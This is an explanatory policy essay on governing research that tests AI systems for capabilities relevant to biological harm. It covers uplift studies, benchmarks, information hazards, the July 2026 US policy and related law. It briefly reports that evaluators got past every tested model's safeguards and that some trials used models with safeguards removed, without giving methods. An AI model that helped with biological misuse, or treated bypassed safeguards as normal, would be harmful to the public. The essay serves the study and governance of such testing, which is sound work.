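# Governing research that tests AI capabilities relevant to biological harm

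## Why can testing an AI system for biological danger itself create danger?

Researchers test AI systems to find out whether the systems could help someone cause biological harm, for instance by guiding an untrained person through demanding laboratory work. AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits run these tests, and developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what controls to put on it. The tests are a form of dual-use research, meaning their results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A finding that helps a developer fix a weakness can also help a malicious person find it. Advisory boards, review committees, funders, journals, companies and governments therefore have some say in which tests go ahead, how researchers design them and who sees the results.

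In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, had to decide whether to publish evidence from its internal studies that people without training had succeeded at difficult laboratory work with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Until then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. AISI decided that the public needed evidence about the pace of AI development, and it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. In it, AISI wrote that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM (a wet lab is a laboratory in which people handle biological materials), and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It did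 not name the tasks, give the number of participants or report how many would have succeeded with the internet alone. AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and said that it aimed to release more of these results later.

An honest reader of that passage learns something worrying and has no means of checking it. A malicious reader learns the same thing.

### Three kinds of test

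A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs specified tasks. Most are benchmarks, which are sets of questions or exercises with fixed scoring. A recent example, in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, has 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat, but a high score does not establish what people could do with the model's help. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. A low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the testers drew out the system's best performance, according to NTI's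 *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the work plan of a group of evaluators convened by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The setting for how much a model reasons before it answers can also change the score, and evaluators do not always report that setting.

Safeguard evaluations test whether the controls on an AI system prevent it from giving harmful help. UK AISI's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have examined, but the effort required varies widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, while the same result took more than seven hours with a model released six months later. This is good evidence that some controls have improved, but it doesn't show what the underlying model can do. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may be a poor guide to risk,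 because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand.

An uplift study is an experiment comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with the system, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio:

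U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a flag that people have gained an ability they lacked. The ratio is intuitive, but it is least stable where it matters most, when unaided success is rare, because one extra success in the comparison group can halve it. It also doesn't reflect how common success is, so a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 scores the same as a rise from 10% to 50%.

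Uplift studies come closest to answering the question that policymakers ask, but they are the hardest to do well. Their results hold for the participants, tasks and models in the study, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm in these studies, although most behavioural science tries mainly to avoid false alarms. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as "safe" unless researchers have shown that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

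None of these methods measures biological risk directly. According to NTI, to infer risk from a test result, an analyst must specify the actor, the setting in which they have the AI system and the route by which they would cause harm, then show that the AI removes or weakens an obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse. A model that answers textbook questions perfectly adds little danger if the person asking cannot get materials or use a laboratory. The risk also depends on the actor. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on it, and insiders can bypass checks altogether. States may gain least relative to their already high capabilities, but a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms.

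Experts also disagree about which obstacles to misuse matter. Many point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain only through laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest paths to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Readers who disagree on this point will draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark score.

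### Information hazards

Much of this field uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sets aside false information, which can also do damage, because the difficult cases are those in which the researchers are right.

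Several of his categories are relevant to AI tests. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea may be all the guidance a capable person needs, and showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard arises when publication draws malicious people to an idea they might have overlooked, even one already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options, most of them ineffective, so experts who publicly concentrate on the few most dangerous ones do part of that person's searching.

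Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. For example, an evaluator who publishes nine results and conspicuously redacts a tenth shows everyone which result to investigate.

### What a test leaves behind

A test of biological capability produces more than a finding, starting with the questions themselves. Even without answers, a good set of questions shows which steps its writers consider difficult and which they consider important, and this is useful to someone who does not know where to begin. Publishing the questions also spoils them as a test, because a model trained on them will score too high.

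Answer keys carry a greater data hazard. A novice who gets advice from a chatbot can't be sure it is correct, and that doubt is an obstacle. Having experts write or check the answers removes the doubt. AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that selected model-written procedures were feasible, which made its scoring more credible but also made those procedures more sensitive than unchecked output.

Transcripts, the records of what participants asked and what the model replied, are probably the hardest case because their scientific value is so high. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks from a 2025 trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave novices stand-in laboratory tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 12 of them succeeded,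 which suggested that they lacked practical skill. The records showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method. The models had often given bad advice at a stage that required no manual skill, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody could have learned this from the success rates. But a transcript that shows a scientist where people went wrong, and which advice would have put them right, would show the same to anyone attempting the task, so for a dangerous task it would amount to a troubleshooting guide.

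Publishing an average score over many tasks is mostly harmless, but a ranking that names the models would show a malicious person which one is most useful, or which one has safeguards that fail in 10 minutes. AISI published how long the safeguards of two models lasted in its tests, but did not name the models.

Some tests also leave behind an altered model. To learn what a system can do, rather than what its safeguards permit, evaluators need a version without safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that some of the models in the Active Site trial had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. The same issue arises with biological AI models, which developers train on data such as gene or protein sequences. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who retrained one on data its developers had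 deliberately left out, which restored some of the ability the developers had tried to exclude. If an altered model leaked, people could use it to answer questions the evaluators never thought to ask, so it could reveal more than a leaked document with a fixed amount of information.

The attention hazard applies to all of these products and to the bare conclusion as well. AISI's findings reached a wider audience through the Transformer article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The article reported that AI made it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert could write a feasible plan for one virology procedure. AISI's figure was an odds ratio of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of people had succeeded with the internet alone, that ratio would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, or 2.7 times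 as many. The more alarming version spreads, and it may persuade the wrong person that the attempt is worthwhile.

It is hard to establish how much harm such attention does. Major newspapers were covering AI and biological weapons by 2026, so another general statement that models can help novices probably does little additional harm. Bostrom warns that repetition can make even public ideas more dangerous, but this concern applies more to details about a particular step, approach or model.

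### The cost of not testing

An institution that ran no tests would avoid all these hazards, but developers would still have to decide whether to release models, and governments would still have to write laws, with less information. Bostrom acknowledges that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

Expert judgement is an unreliable substitute for testing. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with LLMs to complete three core tasks. About 5% did, compared with 7% of the group without LLMs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. The experts overestimated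 the novices' success in this trial, but they could underestimate it next time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its results may not apply to newer ones.

Companies have already had to make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Such precautions are defensible, but they can hamper medical research, which uses many of the same abilities that could aid a weapons programme.

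Evidence is scarce for legal as well as scientific reasons. Researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish their results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Relevant data is often classified, particularly when it concerns states. Bengio and colleagues add that evaluators report their results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. Each restriction may be sensible, but together they leave outsiders unable to tell whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

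### Benign proxy tasks

Researchers usually get around this problem with benign proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills to dangerous ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with a common bacterium, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Proxies can also be simulated. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an evaluation in which its GPT-6.2 Astra model carried out laboratory work on three harmless organisms entirely in simulation.

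It is hard to know whether success at the proxy predicts success at the real task. Checking directly would require people to perform the dangerous task, which the proxy exists to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an indirect check, in which researchers measure how similar tasks are to each other and show that performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks before extending the conclusion to the dangerous one. Their example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25, so a proxy could pass by accounting for just over a quarter of the variation in performance on those other tasks, with most of it left unexplained.

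Testing an AI system on a harmless proxy for a dangerous task can still produce harmful results. The more closely the proxy resembles the dangerous task, the more it reveals about risk, but the more its transcripts and answer keys would help someone attempting the real task. Researchers cannot avoid this tradeoff, so they have to decide how close to make the proxy.

### Whether, how and to whom

Institutions often treat three separate decisions about testing as one. The first is whether to run a test at all. Refusing is the only sure way to prevent the test from creating hazardous material, and institutions must decide before anyone knows what the test would find. The second is how to design the test, including which tasks, participants and models to use, whether to remove safeguards, and which records to keep. These choices determine what sensitive material will need protection. The third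 is what to release, and to whom. There are many options between full publication and silence, because the public, other scientists, the model's developer and a government can each receive a different version. Nobody can recall an answer key once it is online, but withheld results can be released later, as AISI intends for its laboratory studies.

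## Do the rules on dangerous biology research cover tests of AI?

The official rules mostly do not cover tests of AI, because they apply to people who handle organisms and toxins, and many AI tests involve only questions, answers and a computer. A US policy of July 2026 does not restrict such tests unless foreign people or institutions of concern take part, but it applies once a test involves making a dangerous organism. Laws on weapons, exports and secrecy also limit what evaluators can do with information.

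### How biology acquired its review boards

In 1975, molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on conditions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They had voluntarily paused some of these experiments. They decided to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that took this approach in 1976, and research institutions set up biosafety committees to apply them. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the committees have concentrated on accidents ever since.

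After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials began to review how biology research could be misused. An expert committee then identified seven activities that could make biological weapons easier to develop, according to the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), the record of a workshop on publishing computational biology. The committee's 2004 report led the government to establish the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in June 2005. The board had only an advisory role and could give advice only when the government asked for it.

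NSABB's best-known case began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals through the air, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

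This compromise soon proved hard to carry out. Public health laboratories wanted the missing details so they could recognise similar changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them or for keeping them confidential. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The following month NSABB examined revised manuscripts, which suggested that the altered viruses were less dangerous than early accounts had implied, and changed its position. Members voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

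The board took up the problem too late to do much else, because the experiments were finished and reviewers and editors already had copies of the papers. Since then the government has mostly tried to examine risky projects before funding them. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, the government paused funding in 2014 for certain experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. In 2017 it recommended that departments review proposals for such experiments before funding them.

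### What became of NSABB

Critics have complained that officials seldom consulted the board after the H5N1 dispute, and the dates of its meetings support them. According to the charter on its official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board is expected to meet about three times a year. It did not meet between November 2012 and October 2014, and it met five times between June 2017 and September 2026, most recently in November 2024.

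The government did consult the board in February 2022, asking it to evaluate the rules on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In its response, NSABB (2023) proposed substantial changes. It recommended reviewing research that could make any pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, even one that was not especially dangerous to begin with. It also recommended extending dual-use review beyond a short list of agents, and it opposed blanket exemptions for vaccine research and disease surveillance. A 2024 federal policy adopted some of these recommendations but still placed most surveillance and vaccine work outside its strictest category.

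The government also asked NSABB for strategies to manage the risks of computational biology, including ways to evaluate how readily AI models assist with "specific dual-use biology tasks". By September 2026, NIH had posted no report in response. The board had five voting members out of a possible 25, and the charter on its page was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it. Federal law still requires the board to exist, but the July 2026 policy gives it no part in reviewing research.

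### How the July 2026 policy works

A long period of confusion over which rules applied ended on July 28, when the White House published its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), eight days after the date on the document. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

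The new policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To count as DGOF, research must involve working with a biological agent in a way that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". A 2012 policy used a closely matching list of outcomes to decide which work on 15 agents needed extra review. The new ban applies to work on any agent. Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes is "potential DGOF", and agencies can fund it only after a review.

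Before applying for federal life sciences funding, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of the project) must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application. If the work may fall into either category, the investigator and the institutional review entity (IRE) must first analyse its risks and benefits. An IRE has at least five members, all with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community, but it doesn't require any member to understand AI.

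When an agency considers funding a potential DGOF project, the investigator and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan for modifying the experiment so that it does not become DGOF. The agency sends these to an independent third-party body that reviews such projects for the whole federal government. This body should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent cases, and the agency then decides. Its members must cover a list of fields that includes cybersecurity and ethics but not AI. The IRE checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become DGOF, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

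Funding agencies must check the attestations on proposals they are considering, look for risky projects that applicants have missed, and keep records for audit. They must also report each year to the White House on the projects that the review body has examined. The review body will publish an annual account of its recommendations, without sensitive details. This account partly addresses GAO's finding that the health department did not always share key information with the public about its reviews of the risks of pathogen research.

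Most projects will not reach the review body, because their investigators will attest that the work is not DGOF. The body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from those who knowingly make false claims for payment.

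The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter rules, warned that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, includes both comments and reports that 40 projects had been on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Because the penalties are severe and the definitions vague, a cautious investigator may well declare too much or drop a useful project. Neither response would do anything about AI tests that fall outside the definition.

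### The clause on computational research

The policy deals with in silico research, meaning research done entirely by computer, in three sentences. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a computer-designed biological agent that would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless the research involves an entity of concern. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy gives this group no power to review or stop a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described it as an oversight body that would review the technology.

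The U.S. Government's 2024 policy was a little more demanding. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever paid for it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a novel biological agent or of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions were to consider whether the research should happen, then plan how to share the results and data responsibly. The guidance was voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, but some institutions followed it anyway. For example, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the internal policy of the Van Andel Institute, a biomedical institute in Michigan, set out how staff should identify purely computational work of this kind.

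The 2026 policy removed the official encouragement to review computational research. The law had not required this review, and institutions that have to build a new compliance system by January have little reason to add an optional part.

Research that is "not prohibited" is still not fully exempt from the policy. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must check all their life sciences research, which under the policy includes bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. A computational biologist may therefore still have to file an attestation, but will nearly always attest that the work is not DGOF, because DGOF is by definition research "with a biological agent". The policy lists information hazards among the serious consequences that reviewers should consider, but they count only when the project already involves an agent. Information hazards from an AI test that involves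 no agent therefore don't count, even though the most sensitive product of such a test is often a document.

### Three hypothetical studies

Suppose a university team with a federal grant writes several hundred questions about laboratory troubleshooting, asks experts to check the answers, and scores a range of AI models. The work is purely computational and involves no biological agents. If the grant counts as life sciences funding, the investigator attests that the study is not DGOF, and the IRE never sees it. The expert-checked answer key gets no review under the 2026 policy. The 2024 guidance might not have led to a review either, because it concerned research that produces dangerous models, and this team only scores existing ones. If the team retrained a biological AI model to find out what it could do, the 2024 guidance could have prompted a review, but the 2026 policy would not.

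A laboratory trial with harmless proxies is harder to classify. The same university might run an uplift study in which novices carry out a routine exercise with a common bacterium. The clause does not protect this study because it is not purely computational. The bacterium might even count as a biological agent, because the definition includes microorganisms that can spoil food or damage materials. But all seven outcomes concern the organism or its hosts, and the researchers are trying to change what people can do. If the bacterium is no more dangerous afterwards, the study is not DGOF, however much the novices have learned. An institutional review board (IRB) would oversee the protection of participants, and a biosafety committee might check the laboratory work, but neither has a clear duty to ask whether the transcripts would help someone attempt a more dangerous task.

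The policy clearly applies to the third case, in which researchers ask an AI system to design a modified pathogen and then make the pathogen in a laboratory to test the design. If the aim is to make the pathogen more transmissible, federal agencies cannot fund the study. If the outcome is uncertain, the study may be potential DGOF and must go through the IRE and the national review body.

It is unclear, though, how to judge the uncertainty. An outcome counts as having "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts can judge a familiar experiment by looking at similar work, but this test is meant to find out whether the AI system can do something that experts doubt it can. A panel that thought the system incapable could reasonably classify the study as safe, and would discover its mistake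 only when the design worked.

Researchers could also split this third study between two teams. The first could design the agent under one grant, without review, and the second could apply later to make it. Reviewers would see only the second proposal, and the first team might have published the design by then. A laboratory elsewhere with private funding could then make the agent without applying to a federal agency.

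### What agencies still have to settle

The policy's review body was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026. Funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions, and departments have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remain on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In mid-November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) still described implementation as ongoing.

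For AI evaluators, the guidance needs to explain what counts as life sciences research. A study of protein design plainly counts, but a study of whether a chatbot gives accurate biological advice could be research on biology or on software. That classification determines whether anyone has to file an attestation.

Agencies must also explain when computational research "involves" an entity of concern. The policy's table refers to research conducted in a country of concern, or conducted outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. On that reading, a US team could download a model made in such a country and test it in the United States. But "involve" could also cover using a model through its foreign developer's website, or sharing results with that developer so that it can fix a weakness. This is a serious problem for safety work because the best open-weight models,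 whose files anyone can download, come from China, and a ban on contact with their developers would make it harder to report test results.

What counts as "purely computational" also needs attention. An evaluator might send an AI system's instructions to an automated laboratory run by another company without ever handling a sample. That is physical research by any sensible definition, but the evaluator's proposal might describe only software.

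It is not even clear which institutions must have an IRE. One section applies the requirement to institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, and another applies it to every institution that receives federal life sciences money. Under the second reading, many more universities would have a committee that could review AI tests if they wished, but many of these committees would have very little to do.

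This guidance will not apply to most tests by AI companies. An institution with no federal life sciences funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal money. The administration acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all DGOF research, including privately funded work. Laws on AI developers impose separate duties.

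### Treaties, export controls and secrecy

Other laws apply to evaluators whether or not they take federal money. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Governments apply the ban to individuals through national law. In the United States, developing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring life imprisonment, and possessing one without a justification such as genuine research is also a crime. Another statute makes it a crime to distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, either intending them to be used in a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient plans to use them in one.

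These offences mostly depend on purpose or knowledge, so a team that publishes an ill-judged benchmark in good faith has probably not committed one. A laboratory test of an AI-designed agent carries more legal risk. The evaluators would be making something weapon-like to learn whether it could be made, and they would rely on their peaceful purpose to justify it. If a government ran the test in secret, other countries could not verify that purpose, and the Convention has no inspectorate that could check it.

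The main US biosafety law with enforceable penalties, the Federal Select Agent Program, is narrower still. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins, so it doesn't cover a file describing how to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that privately funded research is generally outside federal policy except where this programme applies.

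Export controls do cover information. US rules restrict the transfer of technology for producing certain pathogens and equipment, including transfers to foreign nationals inside the country. Published information is generally exempt, and so is fundamental research that researchers are free to publish. A team that publishes everything may therefore need no licence, but if it accepts restrictions on publication for national security reasons, it may lose the exemption for fundamental research and could then need a licence to discuss controlled technology with a foreign colleague. A company that keeps its results confidential for commercial reasons is in a similar position. As a result, the rules favour publication in some of the cases where it is most dangerous. An evaluator who plans to withhold results should take legal advice before the study starts.

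The US government can classify information that it owns, controls or has paid someone to produce, but it has no general power to classify a private laboratory's biological findings. An evaluator who works under a government contract, or who uses classified intelligence to design a test, may therefore lose control over publication. At the National Academies workshop, Nandi Leslie of the defence company RTX argued that classification is sometimes appropriate but should be used sparingly, so that outside scientists can find errors in models and data.

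Biosafety committees raise the opposite problem, because they have to work in public. NIH requires institutions to post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 1, 2025, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A committee that discussed a sensitive AI trial would have to write its minutes carefully, because listing the study on a university website could create an attention hazard. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed extending the committees' remit from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general, with less paperwork for low-risk research. As NIH (2026) summarised it, the draft covers laboratory work, so benchmarks would remain outside the committees' remit. Trials with harmless proxies might receive less scrutiny than they do now.

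### The UK and the European Union

The UK has no direct equivalent of the July policy. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens must meet security requirements under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, and separate regulations govern work with genetically modified organisms. Major research funders also ask applicants to consider whether their work could be misused. This question is less detailed than the US process, but it covers more than changes to organisms, so an applicant proposing a benchmark would have to consider it.

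British evaluators are also subject to the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Parliament amended the law in 2019 to confirm that academic research can be such an excuse. An answer key for dangerous laboratory work could easily be useful to a terrorist, so a university evaluator would rely on this defence. A company evaluator could argue that safety testing is also a reasonable excuse, but the Act does not mention it.

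The EU likewise divides the subject among several laws. Its rules on worker safety and genetically modified microorganisms apply to laboratories. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires applicants in every field to state whether their results could be misused. In this respect the European approach suits AI tests better than the American one, because the question concerns what people could do with the results. But applicants assess their own projects first, so a project may never get a closer look if they see no danger.

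During the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch government told Fouchier that under EU export law he needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He applied under protest and received one. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, partly because the study had practical aims and so didn't qualify for the exemption for basic scientific research. An appeal court set the judgment aside two years later without settling whether such papers need a licence. That question matters for uplift studies because they have practical aims almost by definition.

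### Should computational work stay free?

People who want to leave computational research alone argue that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology described AI-generated designs as hypotheses that become a concern as biological agents only when someone makes them. Most designs need extensive laboratory work, and many fail. On this view, it is better to control the step from computer to laboratory. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US government strengthened one such control in November 2026 by requiring recipients of federal life sciences funds to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both customers and orders.

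Restrictions also have drawbacks. Gronvall told the workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now spreading among birds and cows, partly because research on it has been so difficult. Reviewing every computational project would require a huge number of experts, most of whom would spend their time approving harmless work. Such reviews might not stop a capable adversary either because, as Stuart noted, retraining can make up for data that developers leave out of a model.

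The case for review rests partly on an experiment that went wrong. Sean Ekins, who runs a small drug discovery company, told the workshop that he and his colleagues had used their AI model to design molecules with properties similar to those of known toxins, including a chemical weapon. They wanted to demonstrate the danger at a conference. Ekins had no training in dual-use research, made no assessment of risks and benefits, and had nobody to answer to, because he owned the company. A journal article about the work went online by mistake and stayed there for a month. People who wanted to use the technology to design chemical weapons later contacted him, and he turned them away.

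This was a computational test of whether an AI system could be misused, and it attracted the wrong people even though nobody had made any molecules. The July 2026 policy would not have covered it, because the work was private, computational and about chemistry. A short conversation with an informed reviewer might have been enough to prevent publication, since Ekins said he would probably not have published had he foreseen the consequences. A review after publication would have helped little. Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a large preprint server, told the same workshop that online papers are copied almost at once and that removing one tends to draw attention to it.

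Stuart's argument is persuasive for untested designs, which may well be useless. It is weaker for expert-checked answer keys and models without safeguards, because both need protection before anyone enters a laboratory.

A rule that covers all AI tests or exempts them all therefore seems hard to defend. Speakers at the workshop suggested an "if-then" approach, in which a specified capability triggers an expert review and everything else proceeds as normal. For AI tests, the trigger could be a plan to produce expert-checked answers to dangerous questions or to remove a model's safeguards. Universities could assign these cases to their IREs without waiting for federal guidance, if they added members who understand AI. This would not cover AI companies, which run many of the most sensitive tests on models that outsiders cannot obtain.

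## How can an institution weigh a study's value against the hazard of its findings?

A university committee that chose to review AI tests would have to compare what people could learn from a test with the harm its findings could do. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a detailed procedure for this. Its Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, scores the hazard of a study's findings on a five-by-five grid and leaves managers to judge the benefits. But the committee should judge the benefits first, because a test that nobody needs isn't worth even a small hazard.

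### When is a test worth running?

A test is worth running if its result could change a decision. If a developer will release a model under its strictest safeguards whatever a test shows, the test has no value for that decision, however accurate it is. The same test could be very valuable if a low score would lead the developer to relax the safeguards for medical researchers, or if a high score would lead it to delay the release. Reviewers can check this by asking a team to list the results it thinks are possible and what someone would do differently after each.

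It also helps to settle in advance what would count as a worrying result. A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights did this before a large study of whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They defined who counted as a non-expert, what the plans had to cover and what improvement would count as material. Participants then wrote plans with or without the model, and experts graded them without knowing who had used it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but that the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. The results informed decisions about safeguards and release. Without criteria set in advance, Amazon could have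 emphasised whichever finding suited it. The study also created a new hazard, because its collection of expert-graded attack plans now has to be protected.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that because evaluators can't test for every danger, they should start with capabilities that could make it easier to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals or plants. A toxin can kill many people but harms only those exposed to it, while a pandemic keeps spreading and may be impossible to contain. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to smaller and more common accidents. They also want evaluators to test for general capabilities rather than work through a list of known pathogens, because a list can miss new threats and give a false sense of security.

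In an earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu and colleagues say such a test should establish whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm, regardless of anyone's intent. A model that made a serious accident more likely would therefore count too. They thought it too vague and too narrow to ask whether an AI tool increases the risk of "bioweapons planning".

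This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but it increases the risk from hazardous findings. The tests that Pannu and colleagues would run first are also the ones whose answer keys and transcripts would be most dangerous if they leaked, so an institution that ranked its projects only by value would start with the most hazardous study.

### How much does a benchmark score tell a decision-maker?

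A result can improve a decision only if the decision-maker understands what it means. Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers. He argues in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that what biosecurity evaluations measure is still far from an estimate of real-world risk.

Two trials published in February 2026 show that written tests can be a poor guide to how much LLMs help novices in the laboratory. In one, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without on written biology questions related to misuse. They also outperformed experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. In the other trial, run by Active Site, LLMs made no significant difference to novices' hands-on work.

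The commentary also points out that neither trial covered the case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would hardly matter in that case. Studying it would be valuable because the result could change how much protection people think laboratory skill provides.

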